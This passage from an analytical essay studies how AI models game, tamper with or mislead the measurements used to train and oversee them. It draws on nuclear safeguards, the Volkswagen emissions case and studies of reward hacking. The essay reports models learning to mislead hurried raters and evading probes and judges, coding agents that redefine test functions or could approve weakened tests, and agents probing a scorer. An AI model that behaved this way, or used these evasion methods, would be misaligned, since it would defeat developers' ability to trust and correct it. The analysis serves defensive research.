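But detection doesn't have to be perfect. If the developer finds and removes half of the AI's labels, the AI's share falls from 20% to 11% and the measured preference for A falls to 48.9%, which restores the correct order. At the 9% rate of outsourced answers in the keystroke study, the measured preference would be about 48%. When people are more evenly split, a smaller AI share can reverse the result. If people preferred A 49% of the time, an AI share of just over 3% would be enough.

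### Scoring raters without knowing the right answers

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) look for AI use in the labels themselves. They measure the agreement between raters that remains after accounting for what an AI would have answered. Rewarding raters for agreement alone would fail, because two raters who copy the same chatbot agree perfectly.

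The developer has a language model answer the questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within a group, a rater gains a point if their answer matches another rater's answer to the same question, and loses a point if it matches the other rater's answer to a different question. The rater's score for the group is the average of points gained minus points lost, and their final score is the average across groups, weighted by group size.

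For questions with more than two options, the method has to learn which answers count as agreeing. Answers h and l agree, given the AI's answer k, if

P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k) > 0,

meaning that two raters give this pair to the same question more often than they would if they answered independently.

For example, careful raters might choose A for 60% of the questions on which the developer's model chose A, while a second AI model might choose A for 80% of them.

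| Raters compared | Agreement on the same question | Agreement across different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| One careful rater and one who copies the developer's model | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Two who copy the developer's model | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Two who copy the second model | 100% | 68% | 0.32 |

Raters who copy the developer's model score zero because their answers add nothing to what the developer already has. But raters who copy the second model can score higher than careful raters, because the developer's model doesn't predict where the second model will choose B. Zhang and colleagues tested five language models on two sets of subjective labels. When the developer and the cheaters used the same model, people's answers consistently had more of this remaining correlation than the AI's.

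The tests of the scores used simulated cheaters, not real ones. The method is best suited to catching people who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. Someone who first forms an opinion and then adjusts it to fit the AI's answer may be impossible to catch without checking many labels against the truth. A sincere rater with unusual tastes could also get a low score, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to learn what different people prefer.

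### Raters whom a model has misled

Consulting an AI can change what a person thinks as well as what they write. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that the resulting data look human but contain the model's distortions. Raters are exposed to this influence even if they never use a chatbot, because their job is to read a model's arguments.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage several thousand words long, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the model was trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, though it was hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted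 rose from 41% to 65%. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence in the reading task, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try in the programming task.

Later work casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training program had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model didn't see the passages at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test human raters.

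In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defends its claim, arguing that real raters don't have time to check long articles either and that many companies also shorten texts during training. The critics have the better case on ordinary training, since a model that can't find the right answer has little to learn except how to sound right. But the raters were real people and did accept more wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that a model can learn to mislead hurried raters when its reward doesn't depend on the facts. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

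No credential addresses this problem. A misled rater is a real person with one account who sincerely gives their own opinion, so the identity check and the typing record will both be correct. Repeated items won't help if the same argument persuades the rater twice. Raters who fall for the same argument also agree with each other, so they may do well under Zhang and colleagues' method.

Adding raters can make the result worse. If each rater independently accepts a wrong answer 65% of the time, a majority of three accepts it 72% of the time. If each accepts it 41% of the time, taking a majority lowers the rate only slightly, to 37%.

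The developer can instead give experts more time and the full source material, then compare their verdicts with the raters' before and after training. If the raters approve more answers after training but the experts don't find more of them correct, the raters have probably become worse at judging the model's answers. In the reading task, three to five people with no time limit established each correct answer. That takes far too long for every label but is feasible for a random sample, if the experts can work out the right answer without relying on the model's argument.

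## What changes when the adversary is a capable AI system

Engineers designed most of the safeguards described so far to counter people, such as a plant operator hiding plutonium. They rely, to varying degrees, on five assumptions about the adversary: it wants to avoid punishment, makes few attempts, can't rehearse against the detector, acts at human speed, and behaves in ways the inspector understands. Which of these assumptions hold depends on whether the adversary is a model in training, a deployed agent (a finished model that carries out tasks with software tools), or the company or state that runs the model.

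| Assumption | Model in training | Deployed agent | Company or state running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to avoid punishment | Only in the sense that low rewards make an action less likely | Nobody can rely on it | Yes, while it still wants to appear honest |
| It makes few attempts | No, it may make thousands between weight updates | No, if many copies run at once | Yes for physical attacks, no for software attacks |
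| It can't rehearse against the detector | No, if the detector affects its reward | Only if it never sees the detector's results | No, it can often get a copy to practise on |
| It acts at human speed | No | No | Partly, because people must still do the physical work |
| The inspector understands it | Poorly | Poorly, though logs help | Fairly well, because its staff and budgets resemble the inspector's own |

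### Punishment and penalties

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) distinguishes covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who cheat openly. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary. But if a state openly breaks a treaty, inspectors learn nothing new from a broken seal, so the chip must disable itself when it detects tampering. Baker adds that weak inspections both fail to deter cheats and give other states a reason to cheat first.

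For a model in training, punishment is a lower reward, and it works only if cheating earns less on average than honest work. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a scoring scheme in which a truthful answer was worth 1, a lie that a detector missed was worth 2, and a lie it caught was worth −1. If the detector catches a fraction p of lies, the average value of a lie is

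2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p.

This is less than 1 whenever p is above one third, so even a detector that catches half of all lies should make honesty more rewarding than lying. The calculation assumes that the detector's misses are random. If it reliably misses one kind of lie, a model that tells only that kind gets 2 every time.

A deployed agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so a penalty affects it only if the developer uses the episode in later training. Withdrawing the agent's access limits the damage, but there is little reason to expect the threat of withdrawal to deter the agent.

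### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose each attempt at tampering has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding undetected. A host that tries once a month for a year has about a 1.2% chance of at least one success. For a model that makes 10,000 independent attempts, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%,

and it succeeds ten times on average. To keep the chance of any success below 1%, the developer would have to reduce the success rate of each attempt to about one in a million. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. That makes the true figure lower, at least until training starts to favour the tricks that work.

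Failed attempts also give the monitor information. If the monitor detects one failed attempt in ten and stops everything at the first alarm, a success comes before the alarm only about 1% of the time, however many attempts the adversary had planned. A state caught cutting into a container faces something like this rule. Training runs usually continue after an alarm, as Xiaomi's did when its system set the rewards of confirmed cases to zero. A developer whose detector often raises false alarms can't practically stop for every one, but could at least stop when a new method of tampering appears.

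Training can turn a single successful act of tampering into a frequent behaviour. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve, an attempt that uses tampering may be the only one in its group to score above average, so the update reinforces only that attempt. If, for illustration, each update multiplied the odds of tampering by 1.5, tampering that began in one attempt in 1,000 would occur in half of all attempts after about 17 updates.

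*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark on which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time. R1-Zero, a version of that model trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this evidence suggestive because it compares only one pair of models.

### Training against a detector

A developer who can detect tampering may want to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector fires. The model can then raise its reward by tampering less or by tampering in ways the detector misses, and training reinforces both.

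In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda gave a small language model programming problems that it could "pass" by redefining the function that ran the tests. They penalised the model when a detector flagged its answer. The detector was either a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, or a larger language model that read the answer. With either detector, the model still ended up tampering with the tests in most training runs.

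The model first evaded the probe by settling on kinds of tampering that the probe had missed from the start. Later, the model's internal activity changed so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training. This second kind of evasion is more worrying because it might also mislead other tools that read the model's internal activity.

Tampered answers increasingly looked like careful work when the detector was a language-model judge. The share with a block of explanation after the code rose from 5% in runs without a detector to 29% in runs with one, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. But each feature correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes (about −0.03), so they explain little of the evasion.

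Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by taking the correct answer and flipping it at random. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With the 90% detector, an honest attempt earned more reward on average (about 1.25) than tampering (0.8). A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will hold up as a penalty.

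Cundy and Gleave found that the outcome also depends on how much the model can try out its own answers during training. Some models that generated answers and received scores for them ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Training models on their own answers still produced honest models if the detector caught enough lies or the training kept the model close enough to its original behaviour.

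Using a detector in training is therefore risky but not always a mistake. Wong and colleagues found that stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed tampering better but also taught evasion more often. They applied these findings to two other tasks and in some cases reduced cheating to its level before training. A developer can also keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only to decide whether to stop training. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training and restarting until that detector no longer flags anything, this too will favour models that evade it.

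A deployed agent may also try to learn how a detector works. When OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed more interested in how their test's scorer worked than in stealing the answers, according to the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How often to inspect, and what to ask

Nuclear inspectors time their visits by how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into weapon components. AI developers would like a similar estimate of how long a model takes to start cheating. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cheating began anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training, depending on which bias in the grader the model could exploit. In the fastest case, an inspection every 100 steps would have come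 after the cheating began. The paper proposes that a model finds an exploit sooner when the exploit closely resembles good work.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict this time before training begins. They recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when cheating first made up at least half of the attempts. Models reached that point sooner when they made more attempts per problem, but not necessarily when they cheated more at the start. A simulator fitted to a few runs of a smaller model predicted the typical time for new training plans with an error of about 11%. Using the simulator, they also found ways of ordering the same problems that let models train almost twice as long before reaching that point. These predictions cover loopholes that the researchers already knew about and could detect, so they don't show how long a model can safely train when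 a loophole is unknown.

Inspectors can often guess why a state would cheat and how many people it would need. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats on domestic rules to tell only a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. A model that cheats has no colleagues who might report it, and its developer may not know what caused the behaviour. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants people investigating agent misbehaviour to check whether particular training runs reinforced it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy addresses the cause.

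### The owner and the model are different adversaries

A company or state that owns the machines can open them and mount physical attacks such as TEE.fail. A model with only software access would need a person or a machine to attach a device to a memory chip for it. Chip makers' refusal to defend against physical attacks is therefore a serious problem for an inspector who doubts the developer, but it matters little to an honest developer who keeps the reward server in a locked room and worries only about the model in training. Firmware flaws threaten both, because attackers can sometimes exploit them without touching the machine.

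A seal protects a boundary, but a coding agent often works inside that boundary with a legitimate account. If the account can approve changes to the test suite, the agent could weaken a test and approve the change itself. The seal on the server cabinet would stay intact, the new test's hash would go onto the approved list, and the log would correctly show an authorised user making an authorised change. To prevent this, the developer should give the agent an account with narrow permissions and require somebody else to approve changes to the tests or grader.

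*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use and classifies adversaries by role as the developer, the organisation that deploys the model, the user, or anyone who later modifies it. Fifteen of the mechanisms rely on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari considers them ready only if the deploying organisation cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

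The two adversaries can also work together. An owner that wants to cheat can have its models search for software flaws, and the models can make many more attempts than its staff could.

### Whether layers are enough

Petrie and Aarne think hardware can help make promises about AI training credible. They propose a small processor, with a published design, that would check what each AI chip computes. An enclosure around both would reveal tampering or respond to it. Random inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would provide further safeguards. The system would not need to be unbreakable, as long as most parties would lose more by cheating than they could gain.

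This argument is strongest when cheating requires altering many devices. An owner evading a limit on large training runs may have to alter thousands of chips. If the owner alters 1,000 of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Baker sketches a system with at least three layers for inspecting AI chips, and argues that, with enough preparation, its main difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that much of the ideal technology doesn't exist yet, but that letting inspectors into data centres can often substitute for it.

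Scher and Thiergart also explain why this might not last. They cite an estimate that today's most serious state hacking operations are comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. With AI systems as good as human experts, such an operation might be more like 100,000 people. Hardware defences would be slow to improve in response. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in protection would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in leading AI development. AI could also strengthen the defences, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a system with goals of its own might sabotage the defences it was meant to improve. They think it is probably futile to try to design protections today that would withstand a superintelligent system.

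The disagreement depends partly on whether the defender knows every way in. If an attacker must get through three independent layers, each of which fails 10% of the time, the attacker succeeds one time in 1,000. But if there are 20 separate ways in and each has a 99% chance of being secure, there is an 18% chance that at least one is open. A model that steals data or falsifies a reward may need only one. Adding layers to the known routes doesn't protect a route nobody has noticed, and a capable attacker may find weaknesses that several layers share.

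The case for layers is stronger when the adversary is an owner who must alter many machines, or a current model whose access the developer can restrict. The tampering in Wong and colleagues' experiments relied on a loophole they had left open, and models trained without the loophole still improved at programming. The sceptics have the stronger argument when a system can find flaws faster than its developers can find and repair them. Nobody has shown how to tell in advance when a model has reached that point.

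### Which methods transfer

Each method in the table is assessed as a defence against a model with software access. Against a company or state, most of them work as they do in arms control.

| Method | Does it transfer? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the grader on a separate machine | Well | Limits what the model can reach, however many attempts it makes |
| Signed, numbered logs | Well | The model can't forge a signature unless it can obtain or use the key |
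| Hashing and attesting the grading program | Well | Someone other than the model must approve the reference values |
| Unpredictable challenges | With changes | Use fresh test inputs and keep the expected answers out of reach |
| Random sampling | With changes | Finds common tampering, but rare tampering also needs automatic checks on every episode |
| Seals | With changes | The model may already be inside, so record what each account does in a log the model can't edit |
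| Erasing keys after tampering | With changes | Revoke the agent's access and pause training automatically |
| Tamper detectors | With changes | Keep at least one out of the reward, and test the others again as training proceeds |
| Monthly or yearly inspections | No | A model can learn to tamper and repeat it thousands of times between visits |
| Threats of sanctions | No | They may deter the owner, but there is little reason to expect them to deter the model |
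| Predicting cheating from motives and budgets | No | Inspectors have no comparable record of how models behave |

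## What a tamper-proof channel leaves open

Suppose a developer applies every anti-tampering method that works against a model, and the model never manages to falsify a reading. The tests run as written, the log is accurate, and the approved grading program calculates the reward. The model can still learn to write software that passes the tests but fails in use.

Here, a channel is "intact" when everything from the sensor to the judge works as designed. This can't include the scene, because the agent has to act there to do the task. The reading from an intact channel is a true record of what the sensor measured, but seals, signatures and attestation can't establish whether that was what the developer wanted.

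### Three routes to a high reading

An agent can put its effort into real work, into polishing appearances, or into tampering. In a causal diagram of the kind that Everitt and colleagues use, the three routes look like this:

real work → goal → reading

polishing → reading

tampering → reading

For a coding agent, real work means repairing the fault. Polishing means getting the tests to pass without repairing the fault, for example by writing code that recognises the test inputs. Tampering means forging the log. The reading also depends on things that no effort by the agent can change, such as the difficulty of the task.

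Sealing the channel prevents only tampering. An agent can still change the scene by doing real work or by polishing its appearance, and an accurate log records the results of either. Roger and colleagues use the term specification gaming for behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted, and treat tampering with measurements as one type of it. Designs that remove an agent's incentive to tamper have the same limit. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that even if their designs work, somebody still has to specify a good reward function.

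### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to spend. Each unit of real work adds 1 point to both the goal and the reading. Each unit of polishing adds 2 points to the reading only, and each unit of tampering adds 5 points to the reading only. If the agent spends w units on real work, a on polishing and b on tampering, then

goal = w

reading = w + 2a + 5b, where w + a + b = 10.

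An agent that maximises the reading spends everything on tampering, so the reading is 50 and the goal is 0. If the developer seals the channel, the agent spends everything on polishing instead. The reading falls to 20, and the goal is still 0. The developer may be worse off, because they now have good reason to trust the reading.

If polishing adds only 0.5 points per unit, the unsealed agent still tampers and scores 50. The sealed agent spends all 10 units on real work because that gives it the most points, and the reading and the goal both reach 10.

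More generally, let polishing add p points per unit and tampering add t. Before sealing, the agent chooses real work only if 1 is greater than both p and t. After sealing, 1 has to be greater only than p. Sealing therefore improves the goal when

p < 1 < t.

Each unit of effort raises the reading by 1 point if spent on real work and by p points if spent on polishing. So sealing the channel helps when tampering was the easiest way to get a high reading and no remaining way is easier than real work.

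The seal doesn't have to be perfect to deter tampering. If it catches a fraction q of tampering, and caught tampering earns nothing, each unit of tampering adds 5(1 − q) points on average. When polishing adds 0.5 points, the agent switches to real work once q is above 80%. When polishing adds 2 points, the agent switches from tampering to polishing once q is above 60%, and improving the seal further doesn't change what the agent does.

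The model is all or nothing because every unit of real work is worth the same. In practice, the first part of a task is often easier than the rest. Suppose the first four units of real work add 3 points each and later ones add 1. With the channel sealed and polishing worth 2 points per unit, the agent spends four units on real work and six on polishing. The reading is 24, but the goal reaches only 12 of a possible 18. Sealing has helped with the easy part of the task, where real work adds more to the reading than polishing does, but not with the hard part.

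Polishing can also do harm. For example, code that recognises test inputs makes a program harder to maintain. If each unit of polishing took half a point off the goal, sealing the channel would lower the goal from 0 to −5, because the agent would switch from harmless forgery to polishing.

### Volkswagen's test mode

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice accusing Volkswagen of violating the Clean Air Act. The notice covered about 482,000 diesel cars sold since 2008, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars' software detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a later total of about 590,000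 vehicles, including models with larger engines.

The exhaust was clean during the test, so accurate instruments gave a low reading. A seal on the instruments would have stayed intact, and a signature on the data would have been valid. Hashing the engine software would not have exposed the cheating unless somebody had also read the code, because the cars were running the software Volkswagen designed for them.

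Volkswagen agreed in its plea deal with the Justice Department that, in about 2006, supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American emissions limits and attract enough customers. They knew that regulators tested cars on rollers, called a dynamometer, using published schedules of speeds known as drive cycles. Their engineers wrote software to recognise those cycles, borrowing the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. One engineer warned colleagues against using Audi's software unchanged because it was "pure" cycle-beating.

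In the model's terms, real work took Volkswagen much more effort than polishing. The company did not need to tamper with the test equipment, so protecting that equipment better would not have changed its choice.

The cars also became better at detecting the test. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, parts began to fail in some cars around 2012, and engineers suspected that running in test mode put extra stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the steering wheel's angle, presumably because a car on rollers doesn't need steering. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions.

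Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, had commissioned their study, which appeared in March 2014. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators innocent technical explanations for the results. The road measurements worked partly because the software was designed to make the cars look clean on the laboratory's drive cycles, not on ordinary journeys.

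The EPA responded a week after the notice by announcing that it would screen cars for software of this kind. NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions* (2015), a trade association news item, reports that the agency would no longer rely only on laboratory tests.

### A robot hand that appeared to grasp

Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating, but a training algorithm can learn to cheat in a similar way without anyone intending it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to simulated robots and video games, with people choosing the better of two short clips of behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), as training went on, the system asked people to judge the pairs it was least certain about.

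For some tasks, people's comparisons were a better measure than a formula. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, based mainly on backward rotation and height, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The camera worked properly, and the evaluators judged honestly what they saw. But a flat picture shows little about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. Lining up the hand with the camera was presumably also easier to learn than closing it on the object.

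The researchers added thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth. In the model's terms, this reduced what the agent could gain from polishing. OpenAI claims only that the lines addressed this problem. A more capable agent, or one given another task, might find a different way to mislead someone watching a video.

Everitt and colleagues might classify the robot's behaviour as reward-input tampering. They define input tampering by the relationship between the observation and the features that matter for the task, so that it covers cases like holding a picture in front of a camera, which doesn't change how the camera works. Here, the robot appeared on camera to be holding the object when it was not. Sealing the camera would not have helped, because the robot had to be able to move its hand in front of it.

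### Better measures or better seals

In both cases the remedy was a better measure. Someone might conclude that developers should spend their money on measures and leave seals to arms inspectors. The opposing argument is that a better measure is worthless if the agent can forge its result. The effort model supports both arguments:

| | Polishing adds 2 per unit | Polishing adds 0.5 per unit |
|---|---|---|
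| Unsealed channel | Reading 50, goal 0 | Reading 50, goal 0 |
| Sealed channel | Reading 20, goal 0 | Reading 10, goal 10 |

From the top left, adding only a seal or only a better measure does not improve the goal, but adding both raises it to 10. A developer who tried them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither works.

The case for better measures is stronger when a developer can combine several. Suppose the reading is the lowest of three scores. A unit of real work raises all three by 1 point, while a unit of polishing raises one of them by 2 points. The agent must polish all three to raise the reading, so polishing adds two thirds of a point per unit, and real work is the better choice in a sealed channel. With six scores, even tampering that raised one score by 5 points per unit would add only five sixths of a point to the reading, so the developer would not need a seal.

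This advantage disappears if one action can falsify every score. In Roger and colleagues' programs about a diamond in a vault, one possible action replaces the whole vault with a fake that has similar properties to one containing a diamond. Likewise, if a coding agent's test results all pass through one log that it can rewrite, it can forge six scores about as easily as one. The measures therefore need separate channels, or a seal on any part they share.

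Several checks can also fail together if an agent forges the evidence for each one. Roger and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, write stories about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and analyses the company's transactions. In one story, the system plans to build a counterfeit bank website, send the auditor a deceptive email and fabricate transaction records. In 16% of the 3,825 stories in the training set, the system meets its target and all three checks indicate success. In another 13%, the system misses its target but all three checks still indicate success. These figures don't show how often a real system would fool all three checks, because the stories are fiction and the researchers prompted for deception.

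The Volkswagen settlement raises a similar concern, because it required the company to test its own cars on the road with portable instruments of the type that had exposed the cheating. Road testing is a better measure than the laboratory test, but Volkswagen controls the instrument and has the most to gain from a low reading. Anyone who relies on the results needs assurance that the company has not altered the instrument or the data, as the IAEA does when it shares a plant operator's equipment. The settlement also required an independent compliance monitor for at least three years.

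Seals also make it easier to discover that a measure is bad. When two measures disagree, an investigator has to work out whether one of them is poor or somebody has falsified a reading. Volkswagen gave regulators false technical explanations for 18 months, and it would have had another to offer if they had also doubted the integrity of the laboratory or road data. Similarly, when software passes its tests but fails in use, a developer can rule out a forged log much faster if the log is signed and out of the agent's reach, and can then conclude that the fault lies in the tests.

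But nobody can improve a measure indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues show that if a fixed sequence of decisions reliably completes a task, there is a reward function, based on everything the agent has done and observed, that rewards only that behaviour. In one of their toy worlds, the function would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. Anyone who could write such a function would already know how to do the task and could program the agent directly. A useful measure has to reward success without prescribing every step, which leaves room for behaviour the developer did not foresee.

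The people who favour better measures are right about Volkswagen and the robot, which could get good readings without touching the channel. A coding agent that can edit its own test log needs the seals that others favour, because it has no reason to do anything but edit the log, however good the tests are. Developers need to know which way of getting an undeserved good reading is currently easiest, because making any other way harder will not change the agent's behaviour until they have dealt with that one. They can find it by examining high-scoring episodes, since an agent that maximises the reading will already be using it if training has discovered it.

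The developer can also reduce the effort that real work takes. If better tools or easier tasks meant that each unit of work added 3 points instead of 1, an agent in a sealed channel would choose real work even if polishing were worth 2. This fits Wu and Tang's experiment, in which one of two models stopped tampering for good when the programming problems were easier. An AI developer can choose which problems to train on and in what order, whereas the EPA could not make it cheaper for Volkswagen to build a clean diesel engine.
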